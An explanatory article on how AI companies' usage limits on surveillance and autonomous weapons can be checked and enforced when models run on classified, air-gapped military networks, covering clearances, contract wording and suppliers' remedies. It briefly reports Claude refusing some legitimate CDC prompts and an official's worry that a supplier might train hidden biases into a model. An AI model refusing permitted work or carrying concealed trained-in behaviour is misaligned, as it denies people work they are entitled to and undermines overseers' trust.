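# Enforcing limits on military AI use when the checkers work inside the classified system

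## Classified networks, clearances and the problem of checking from inside

Since 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has signed agreements with leading American AI companies to run their models on its secret networks. Some of these companies set usage limits, meaning rules on what the military may do with a model, and often call them "red lines". Two recurring limits ban mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision. A usage limit can be set out in a contract, a company's policy, a law or a military directive, but in every case someone has to notice when a unit breaks it. On a classified network, a government-controlled computer network for secret information, only people the government has let in are in a position to notice.

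Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and forbade both uses, ran into this early in 2026. Claude was running on classified networks inside software from Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and the military used it in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. According to a senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed any specific operation with the Pentagon and had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. The accounts conflict, but neither describes Anthropic looking up the answer itself. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that when Bloomberg News later asked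 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had a role in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

Neither episode necessarily breached Anthropic's two limits, but the company would have had the same trouble finding out if one had. Anthropic was the supplier, the company that develops the model. Palantir was the integrator, the contractor that builds the model into the operator's software. The operator is the military or intelligence unit that uses it. Anyone who could see what Claude did in the raid either worked for the government or needed its permission to look.

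### Who may look

The classification system sorts information by the harm that disclosure would do. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels: confidential, where disclosure could damage national security; secret, where the damage would be serious; and top secret, where it would be exceptionally grave. To read information at a given level, a person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and hold a clearance, which is the government's decision that it can trust them with secrets up to that level.

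A clearance alone is not enough to gain access to classified information. The order also requires a "need-to-know", which means that someone in the executive branch must determine that the person requires this particular information for an authorised government task. An official can therefore refuse access to a supplier's engineer who holds a top secret clearance, even without doubting the engineer's loyalty, on the ground that repairing a server does not require reading what analysts typed into it.

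Intelligence agencies further restrict access by dividing their most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own access list. A person on one list may not know that other compartments exist. The Pentagon similarly has special access programs, whose access rules go beyond the normal ones for the same classification level. So a checker with a clearance and a good reason to study the AI system might still not know that one program on the network uses it for a purpose nobody told them about.

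People handle compartmented intelligence in accredited secure rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), where phones, cameras and personal laptops are not allowed. A contractor who sees something odd on a screen cannot photograph it, and cannot lawfully describe it to an uncleared colleague at head office, even if that colleague wrote the limit.

The networks are air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet or to the supplier's ordinary systems. The Pentagon grades its cloud computing by "impact level". Impact Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Impact Level 7 is the tier above. At these levels, "cloud" means data centres set apart for classified work, so a company can truthfully call a deployment cloud-based even when most of its staff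 cannot access it.

Before a system goes live on such a network, a senior "authorizing official" has to accept the security risk and sign an authorization to operate. For cloud services, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's networking, makes its own assessment first. When Claude arrived, only a limited number of companies held the agency's Level 6 accreditation, including Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's Claude AI models now available for US defense agencies*. These approvals assess whether the system will protect the secrets inside it, not whether a supplier's usage limits will hold. They are also under pressure to go faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth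 Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

### One request, from the analyst to the model and back

Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a summary of several hundred reports that mention phone numbers on a list. In the arrangement Neowin described, the analyst works in Palantir's AI Platform, and Claude runs through Amazon SageMaker, a service for hosting models, in a Level 6 environment that Palantir operates with Amazon's support. The Pentagon has since moved its Palantir work to other companies' models, but much the same kinds of companies handle a request to any model inside an integrator's software.

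The analyst who types the request at a terminal knows whose numbers these are and why they matter, and a supervisor may too. Agencies also monitor what users do on classified networks, mainly to catch leaks, so the operator's security staff may be able to see the request. All of these people answer to the operator or the department above it.

The integrator's software then gathers the reports, checks that the analyst is allowed to see them, adds instructions and sends the bundle on. The bundle may contain no information about whose phones they are. Palantir engineers with the right clearances and access could in principle read the bundle in the software's logs. It is not public whether their contract allows this, or whether anyone has asked them to look for breaches of another company's limits.

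Next the bundle reaches the model, on machines that the cloud provider's cleared technicians keep running. Those technicians have little reason to read the traffic. The model's training may lead it to refuse the request. A use filter, a program that flags or blocks requests likely to break a limit, may also stop it, if someone has installed one. (Companies call these filters "classifiers", a word that has nothing to do with classified information.)

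On an ordinary commercial service, the supplier controls how flagged exchanges are handled, and its staff can examine one the same afternoon. On an air-gapped network, the supplier has handed over a copy of the model, and flags go only where someone inside has arranged to send them. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, counts local deployment among Claude's attractions for military work because it keeps classified information inside secure government networks. Local deployment also shuts the supplier out unless the government admits some of the supplier's staff.

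The answer travels back through the integrator's software to the analyst's screen. From there it may go into a briefing, a watch list or a list of targets. This step, where a summary is put to use in surveillance or a strike, can happen outside the AI system. The logs may record the request and the answer but not what anyone did with them.

OpenAI says it has secured more visibility than this. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company runs what it calls its safety stack, which consists of the model's safety training, filters and monitoring. It also has staff with security clearances working on the deployment. Some are engineers who help the government use the system, and others are safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI does not say which requests these people can read.

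The contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit confirm part of this account. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in the combatant commands that run operations. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out in full. The xAI and Google papers contain no such section, but that proves little because the Pentagon had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

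### From four contracts to eight agreements

Claude had a head start over models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced their partnership on 7 November 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models*, 2024). About eight months later, on 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

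In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). Such language, also called an "all lawful uses" clause, lets the operator use a model for anything the law permits. xAI accepted such a clause for classified systems on 23 February, according to the chronology in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei the next day and demanded that Anthropic accept the same terms. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

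On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its agreement that day and added wording on surveillance on 2 March. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) confirms that Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. Courts have since ruled both for and against the company.

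News of Google's agreement came out in the last week of April. The Pentagon announced seven companies on the morning of 1 May and added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), so press counts differ. The final list in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* is SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, a Pentagon under secretary told reporters (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

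### Whether anyone can tell

In the public debate over these events, people have conflated three questions: whether a limit is right, whether it binds the operator, and whether anyone can tell if the operator complies.

People disagree about the limits themselves for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. Anthropic held that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The official who spoke to Axios replied that both of Anthropic's categories contain too much grey area, and that the military cannot negotiate with a company over individual uses. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

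Google's agreement states that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

Even a wise and binding limit does little if nobody outside the operator can tell when a unit breaks it. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms, but it would first have to learn of the violation. Google employees who protested their company's agreement worried about uses they could neither see nor verify.

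Outsiders cannot currently establish the wording of some limits. One contract document released under the lawsuit called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. That may well be true, but neither side produced the final text. Congress lacks details too, according to Warren (2026), a Democratic senator. She complained to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had disclosed only that the May agreements allow all "lawful operational use".

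Much therefore depends on how independent the checkers are. OpenAI says its set-up will let it "independently verify" that the military respects its red lines. OpenAI pays the staff who do the checking, which gives them some distance from the unit they watch. But they can watch only while the government maintains their clearances, accepts their need-to-know and gives them physical access. This makes it an internal check, meaning one done by people who answer to the operator or depend on it for access.

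Verification is independent when the operator cannot remove the checkers, block their access to information, or stop them from disclosing what they find. An operator can remove a checker by having their clearance withdrawn or their contract ended. It can block access by leaving the checker off a compartment's access list, and prevent disclosure by keeping a finding classified. Few real checkers have all three protections, so independence is partly a matter of degree.

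A cleared engineer who sees flagged requests every day can catch a careless breach that an outside auditor would find a year late, if at all. Internal checks are less reliable when the operator's leadership wants the forbidden use, because those leaders can revoke the engineer's access and have the most reason to do so.

Internal checks can also weaken without anyone attacking them. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its responsible-AI division, which helps teach the department's own AI guidelines, to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. The public knows this because the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and cannot be dismissed by the Pentagon, published it on 14 October, as reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The same auditors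 asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Three of the ten did not know. For this finding, even the outside auditors relied on what insiders told them in a survey.

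## Writing a limit that a checker can test

A cleared engineer who comes across a suspicious request can judge it only by the request, the answer and perhaps the name of the data set. If a limit depends on something else, such as a commander's purpose or an unpublished legal opinion, the engineer can raise a suspicion but cannot establish a breach. Enforcement therefore depends partly on how the limit is drafted, before the model is in use.

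### What the wording has to settle

Police can enforce a speed limit because the wording, and the law behind it, leave little open. The limit applies to drivers, concerns their speed and covers a marked stretch of road. Ambulances are exempt, a radar reading shows a breach, and a court settles disputes. "Drive considerately" gives an officer much less to go on, and "no mass domestic surveillance" is about as loose. Before a checker can apply it to a particular request, someone has to settle six things:

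- the actor: whose use counts, and whether that includes a contractor, or a unit that runs a search as a favour to another agency
- the act: whether the limit covers only collecting information, or also searching it, combining it and drawing conclusions from it
- the data: which people the limit protects, how many of them make surveillance "mass", and whether it matters how the government got the information
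- the exceptions: court orders, for example, or the military's records on its own personnel
- the evidence: which record would show a breach, who keeps it and whether the checker may read it
- doubtful cases: who decides them, and whether the use may go ahead in the meantime

Drafters focused on principles can easily overlook the evidence needed to check for a breach. Even a clear ban is useless to a checker who cannot open the only log that would show one.

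### The terms of 28 February

OpenAI published excerpts from its Pentagon contract on 28 February 2026 and further wording on 2 March. The rest of the contract is not public and may define terms used in the excerpts or rank one clause above another, so any reading of the excerpts is provisional.

The main permission lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", so a checker would have to prove that a use was illegal to show that it fell outside the permission. Engineers are poorly placed to do this, and a lawyer might lack the materials. Laperruque (2026) writes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying personal data in bulk, despite years of questions from Congress, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice. He also describes Justice Department memos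 from 2001 that approved dragnet surveillance of Americans. The government later withdrew them as unsound, but officials had treated them as the law for years, and a checker who looked at the file during that time would have found a legal approval.

Presidential policy has since used much the same standard. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", so a checker would again have to show that a use lacked authority or broke the law.

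OpenAI's February excerpts contain a narrower ban, on "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities include the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and intelligence statutes, and Executive Order 12333, the standing presidential order on intelligence collection. A checker would have to prove that someone monitored Americans under no constraint, but almost every real programme has some limit, such as one city, one month or one approved purpose. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that any constraint might take the monitoring outside the ban, and that the phrase "as consistent with these authorities" ties the ban to the same laws the government already cites to justify buying data.

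An OpenAI spokesperson put the limit more plainly, saying the system could not collect or analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that words such as "open-ended" and "generalized" still make this less than a complete prohibition. They also make a checker's work harder, because each added adjective is one more thing to prove.

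### Bought data on Americans

The words "private information" caused the most trouble. Phone apps record where their users go, and brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to demand a person's location history from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker.

In a January 2021 memo, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercially available data for intelligence purposes (Common Dreams, 2021). According to Army Major Steven Szymanski, the agency reasoned that the ruling concerned law enforcement, and Wyden introduced a bill that April to require a court order or warrant for such purchases.

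According to the memo, as reported in Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021), DIA paid another agency to buy phone location data, which arrived with American and foreign phones mixed together. DIA then moved the American location points into a separate database, which its analysts had received permission to search five times in two and a half years. DIA could give Wyden that number because it had separated the data and required permission for each search.

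Five years later, buying such data was still lawful. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that an agency that bought enough of it and analysed it with AI might in effect be carrying out mass surveillance. A model can follow everyone in the file, not just the few phones an analyst can follow by hand.

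A dispute over commercial data helped to end the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Transformer, Under Secretary Emil Michael wanted the company to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as locations and web browsing. Anthropic would let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), but it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. Michael said that Anthropic wanted to keep the military from using any public database, and that this would hurt readiness. Both descriptions may be sincere, because a phone directory and a data broker's record of where a million phones were overnight are both unclassified and available to any buyer. A limit that does not distinguish between them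 will ban too much or permit too much.

OpenAI staff at first said their contract already covered bulk analysis of bought data. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said the agreement did not permit it, but could not point to a clause. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority for the practice, but the DIA memo contradicts her claim. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the original wording mentioned only "private information" and so did not stop the Pentagon from using data from brokers.

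The amendment of 2 March provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence records that the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) printed the same language. The new text explicitly covers both buying commercial data and using it. It also drops the word "unconstrained" and does not require the surveillance to be "mass", so surveillance of one American could breach it.

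The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in a limit require a checker to prove a state of mind. Intent is easy to prove if an analyst types an American's name into a search. It is harder to prove with bulk data, because agencies generally describe the Americans in it as incidental. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the command held location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking of any of them. A system log can show that a search ran across such a file. To show the search's purpose, a checker would need the order behind it, the analyst's written justification, or the messages between the analyst and whoever gave the order, and the operator holds all of these.

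The phrase "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" also makes the limit harder to test. According to Laperruque, the government has long held that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching what it already has, and the laws cited in the contract do not generally define "tracking" or "monitoring". If a user asked which phones were at both a courthouse and a union hall last Tuesday, an official could say that a single question is not tracking because it follows nobody over time. The contract's reference to "use" of bought data is a good counterargument, but it appears in a sentence about what the Pentagon "understands", and the excerpts do not provide for anyone to settle the disagreement.

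The amendment only partly closes the gap. It would probably forbid DIA's five searches of the American database, as described in 2021, because someone chose to search for phones in the United States. It would probably allow the bulk purchase, and it might allow a model that sorted the whole file by country.

OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. The published clauses do not include this promise, but it may be the easiest to check, since a checker would need only a list of account holders and their employers. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another unit to run a task for it. The second possibility is plausible, because DIA got its phone data by funding "another agency", according to a memo quoted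 in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon spy agency buys US smartphone data without warrant, memo says*. An exclusion based on legal authority would be harder to test than one based on employer. Nolan explains that DIA works partly under Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the military, and partly under Title 50, which governs intelligence, and that the same analysis of the same data can fall under either.

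### Human control and Directive 3000.09

The February excerpts forbid letting the system direct an autonomous weapon independently, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A checker would have to prove both that the model directed a weapon independently and that some rule required human control in that case. The clause's strength depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes for itself, above all the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09.

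Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must make sure the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both kinds need realistic testing and a legal review.

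Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. Exempt from this review are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles, and non-lethal systems that act only against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. When the 2023 version of the directive came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

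A checker with access to the files could test much of this quickly by confirming that the approvals, the legal review and the test reports exist, along with the written determination the directive calls for when a programme claims an exemption. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to test. The phrase has no formal or agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting. That reason is fair, since a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles leaves no time for the deliberation one would want before a drone attacks a person. But without a definition, a checker who disagrees with a commander about the right level has only an opinion to set against the commander's. The standard also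 does not require constant human control, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that an approved autonomous weapon needs none and that OpenAI's clause does not cover it.

Even the more precise definitions are hard to apply in practice. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets or the drones did.

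For a language model on a classified network, the directive's scope may matter more than any of its definitions. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover a model that drafts target lists at a headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring such tools under the directive.

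OpenAI relies partly on a physical limit. Its models run in data centres, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Checking where copies of the model are is a good test, but it would not catch a model in a data centre that ranks targets for people who approve them without thinking. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose human reviewers spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target. If a limit required a record of who reviewed each target, for how long and with what information, a checker would at least have that record to examine.

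The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The department set out tenets based on those principles in a 2021 memo, which does not have the force of an instruction, KJZZ reports. Four of the ten project officials surveyed by the Government Accountability Office said their requirements were not aligned with them.

### Which version of the rules applies

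All these clauses depend on laws and policies that the government can change. OpenAI says later changes would not loosen the limits, because its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". Jain told Nolan on 2 March that nothing the company had released would prevent the cited policies from changing, and the wording published later that day does not resolve his objection.

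The text only partly supports OpenAI's claim. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names and don't identify a version, since Congress has amended both laws many times. An unpublished clause may fix the versions. If so, OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing it.

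The question became practical in June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline is unclear from the public record, and OpenAI's contract still cites the 2023 text. If a new version requires less of commanders, OpenAI can point to the 2023 date, the Pentagon can point to "Department policy", and a checker will not know which rule to apply. The parties could avoid this by attaching copies of the rules to the contract and stating that those copies govern.

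### A worked rule

Suppose the parties wanted to turn "no mass domestic surveillance" into something a cleared engineer could apply. One version, with invented numbers, might read:

> No one may use the model through a Pentagon account, for their own unit or for anyone else, to search, sort, link, score or summarise information about more than 100 people in the United States for one task in any 30 days. A phone or online account counts as a person. The limit applies however the government obtained the information and whether or not the user meant to include Americans. The exceptions are the department's administrative records on its own personnel; searches authorised by a court order; and removing records of people in the United States from a data set, if the user then deletes them. Each request must carry a task number, the name of the data set, an estimate of how many people in the United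 States it covers, and any exception claimed. A missing entry is itself a breach. If the estimate or the exception is in doubt, the request waits for a written ruling from a named official outside the requesting unit, and the supplier's cleared staff receive a copy.

The rule protects people by location because a checker can often see location in the data. FISA's term "U.S. person" would be harder to check because it covers citizens and permanent residents but not a foreign student in Ohio, and phone records don't show immigration status. However, an American travelling abroad loses this rule's protection. The required entries also let a checker do most of the work without reading the secret material, which need-to-know might forbid them to read.

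Now suppose an analyst asks for a summary of 400 reports on a foreign artillery brigade. The entry records an estimate that the reports mention six people in the United States, mostly officers' relatives. The request is allowed because it is not mass surveillance, though other laws may restrict what the analyst does with those six names.

An officer preparing to send troops to an American city loads a broker's location file and asks which phones were at three recent demonstrations and where their owners sleep. The entry records 40,000 phones, all in the United States, and no exception. The query is therefore forbidden, even if the officer only wanted to plan road closures. Under the March wording, the checker would probably also find it forbidden, but would first have to argue that the query amounts to "tracking" and that the officer acted deliberately.

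In the doubtful case, a unit buys a broker's location records for two million phones, collected through a weather app popular in the Middle East, and asks the model which phones visited a foreign missile depot. The broker thinks about 1% of the phones, or 20,000, are in the United States. The unit promises to delete those records, but the model would have to go through every record to answer, and the broker may be wrong. Under the March wording, a checker who wanted to object would have to show that the unit meant to monitor Americans, and would almost certainly fail. Under the worked rule, the checker can refer the request after seeing only that 20,000 is more than 100 and that the exception may not fit. A sensible ruling would have the unit remove the American records and log how many it deleted before asking about the depot.

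A numerical rule would partly address the Pentagon's complaint about grey areas, but it would add to the case-by-case negotiation that the Pentagon also objects to. A ruling that takes two days could be useless in a war, so the parties might add an emergency exception that lets the unit proceed and explain itself in writing afterwards. Units would also be tempted to evade the rule by opening a new task number for every 99 people or understating their estimates. But a checker reading the log can find a string of near-identical tasks or an estimate that does not match the data.

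## Who has the authority to enforce the limit

Suppose a cleared engineer finds that an analyst has split one search of 40,000 American phones into hundreds of small tasks to stay under a limit. The engineer tells the supplier's staff who are allowed to hear about it. The supplier's options then depend mostly on its contract, because it may have little or no technical control over a model on an air-gapped network.

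### What a supplier can do about a breach

The mildest response is to object. The contract should name an official who must answer objections by a set deadline, and it should state that objecting is not a breach. Secrecy may keep the chief executive and most of the company's lawyers out of the discussion.

Protecting suppliers who ask questions matters because their questions can be held against them. In the four-page memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that the company's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. He apparently meant the conversation with Palantir about the Maduro raid. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody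 disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to it.

A supplier can also block the request. To do this, it needs the right to install a use filter or train the model to refuse, and a promise that the operator will not remove these safeguards. On an air-gapped network, it must do most of this before delivery, without knowing which secret tasks the model will be given. Anthropic's commercial service can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, its version for national security users, only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Judge Lin called the company's usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit".

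Withholding updates puts less pressure on the operator than it would with ordinary software. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. If a supplier withholds the replacement, the old model keeps running unchanged, and secrecy may prevent the supplier from learning whether the offending unit wanted a new one. If the contract promises new versions as they come out, withholding one would breach it.

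Suspending the service would hurt the operator immediately, but Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model it has delivered. The integrator or cloud provider would have to suspend it, so the contract would have to require them to act on the supplier's notice even if their government customer objected. The standard disputes clause in federal procurement contracts also requires a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. It is not public whether the AI agreements include that clause, or whether OpenAI's engineers, who work on the deployment, may cut off a user.

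A supplier needs an express right to terminate, since federal procurement contracts ordinarily let the government terminate for convenience but don't give the contractor the same right. OpenAI says it can terminate if the government violates the terms. The contract should also require the operator to delete its copy of the model by a fixed date and let someone confirm the deletion, because the supplier cannot check this itself. Withdrawing a model takes time even when the supplier cooperates. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude, and the department's own removal order allowed 180 days.

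The government might refuse to let a supplier withdraw. In February Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on whether the Act allows this.

The supplier's last resort is to sue. Anthropic's usage policy bound the integrators, the companies through which the Pentagon obtained Claude. A subcontractor generally cannot bring its own contract claim against the government, so an integrator would have to sue its own customer.

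Evidence would be a bigger problem, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), contractors on a cancelled stealth aircraft argued that the government had withheld secret knowledge they needed to build it. The Supreme Court held that secrecy prevented a fair decision on that argument, so neither side could recover money from the other. A supplier alleging a forbidden search could also be left without a remedy, because its proof would be the classified search itself. Anthropic's lawsuits avoided this problem because they concerned negotiations, official memos and social media posts. In the California case, the government filed its whole administrative record in public.

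### If the safety stack blocks a lawful use

OpenAI has agreed that the Pentagon may use its system for all lawful purposes, but it also says it keeps full discretion over the safety stack. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, asked which clause of the agreement prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use.

Suppose a medical officer asks for a summary of a captured manual on nerve agents, to decide what protective equipment to order. The request is lawful, but a filter meant to prevent people from making chemical weapons blocks it. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that OpenAI promised a system for all lawful purposes and failed to supply one. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the clause covers what the Pentagon may ask for but doesn't guarantee that the model will answer.

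The published wording partly supports both sides. It makes the permission consistent with "operational requirements", which helps the Pentagon, and with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which helps OpenAI if its safety stack counts as one. OpenAI's reading seems slightly better, because permission to use a product is not normally a promise about everything the product will do. But an unpublished clause could favor the Pentagon instead, for example by ranking the permission above the safeguards or by setting a maximum rate of refusals. If the disputed contract document calling for "minimal refusal rates" were in force, the Pentagon could treat frequent blocking as poor performance.

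Safeguards can block legitimate work, as they did in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly as a reason to distrust the company. A contract could prevent some of these problems by specifying who reviews a disputed block, how quickly, and whether the block stays in place during the review.

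Google's agreement, as the press described it in April, deals with the conflict more directly. It gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Google can install a filter that stops the medical officer, but if an official asks for its removal, Google has to help. The reported terms leave some room for argument about how much help Google must give. Changing a filter's threshold may take an afternoon, but removing a refusal that the model learned in training may require retraining it.

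The term that denies Google a veto covers only lawful decisions, so Google might claim a right to block an unlawful one. It would then have to prove that the use was unlawful, and its loosely worded ban on mass surveillance would be little help.

On paper, OpenAI has kept more control than Google, provided its contract matches its public description. But because OpenAI has discretion over its safety stack, it could loosen a filter under pressure from its customer without breaking any published term. A firmer arrangement would require the supplier to keep certain safeguards in place and any change to be recorded in writing.

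### The Pentagon's argument and the suppliers' reply

The Pentagon's argument begins with who has the right to decide. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which makes the laws that bind them, but they don't elect the head of an AI company. When Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, he accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, a limit that goes further than the law replaces a public decision with a private one, even if the limit is wise. Another company could also forbid something that most voters want the military to do.

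Commanders also need tools that will not refuse. A model that stops in the middle of an operation could get people killed, and an officer in combat cannot wait for a company's lawyers. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Even so, exceptions that depend on a phone call are poorly suited to war. A military that buys from eight suppliers might also have to plan around a different set of rules for each.

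In his memo, Michael also described AI models as black boxes that are acutely vulnerable to manipulation, and worried that a supplier with strong views about warfare might train hidden biases into one. He thought the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic not to do this.

Officials present the rule against outside control as department policy. The published document closest to such a rule is Hegseth's January AI strategy, which orders the Pentagon's buyers to put "any lawful use" language in contracts. The order appears in a section subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It gives buyers a reason to refuse a supplier's usage limit, but does not make it unlawful for a company to ask for one or settle whether a model may have built-in refusals.

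Anthropic accepted much of the argument about who decides. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to particular operations. He had told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. That applied to surveillance as well as weapons, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A company can state such limits without trying to command the military, as an aircraft manufacturer does when it states a maximum load.

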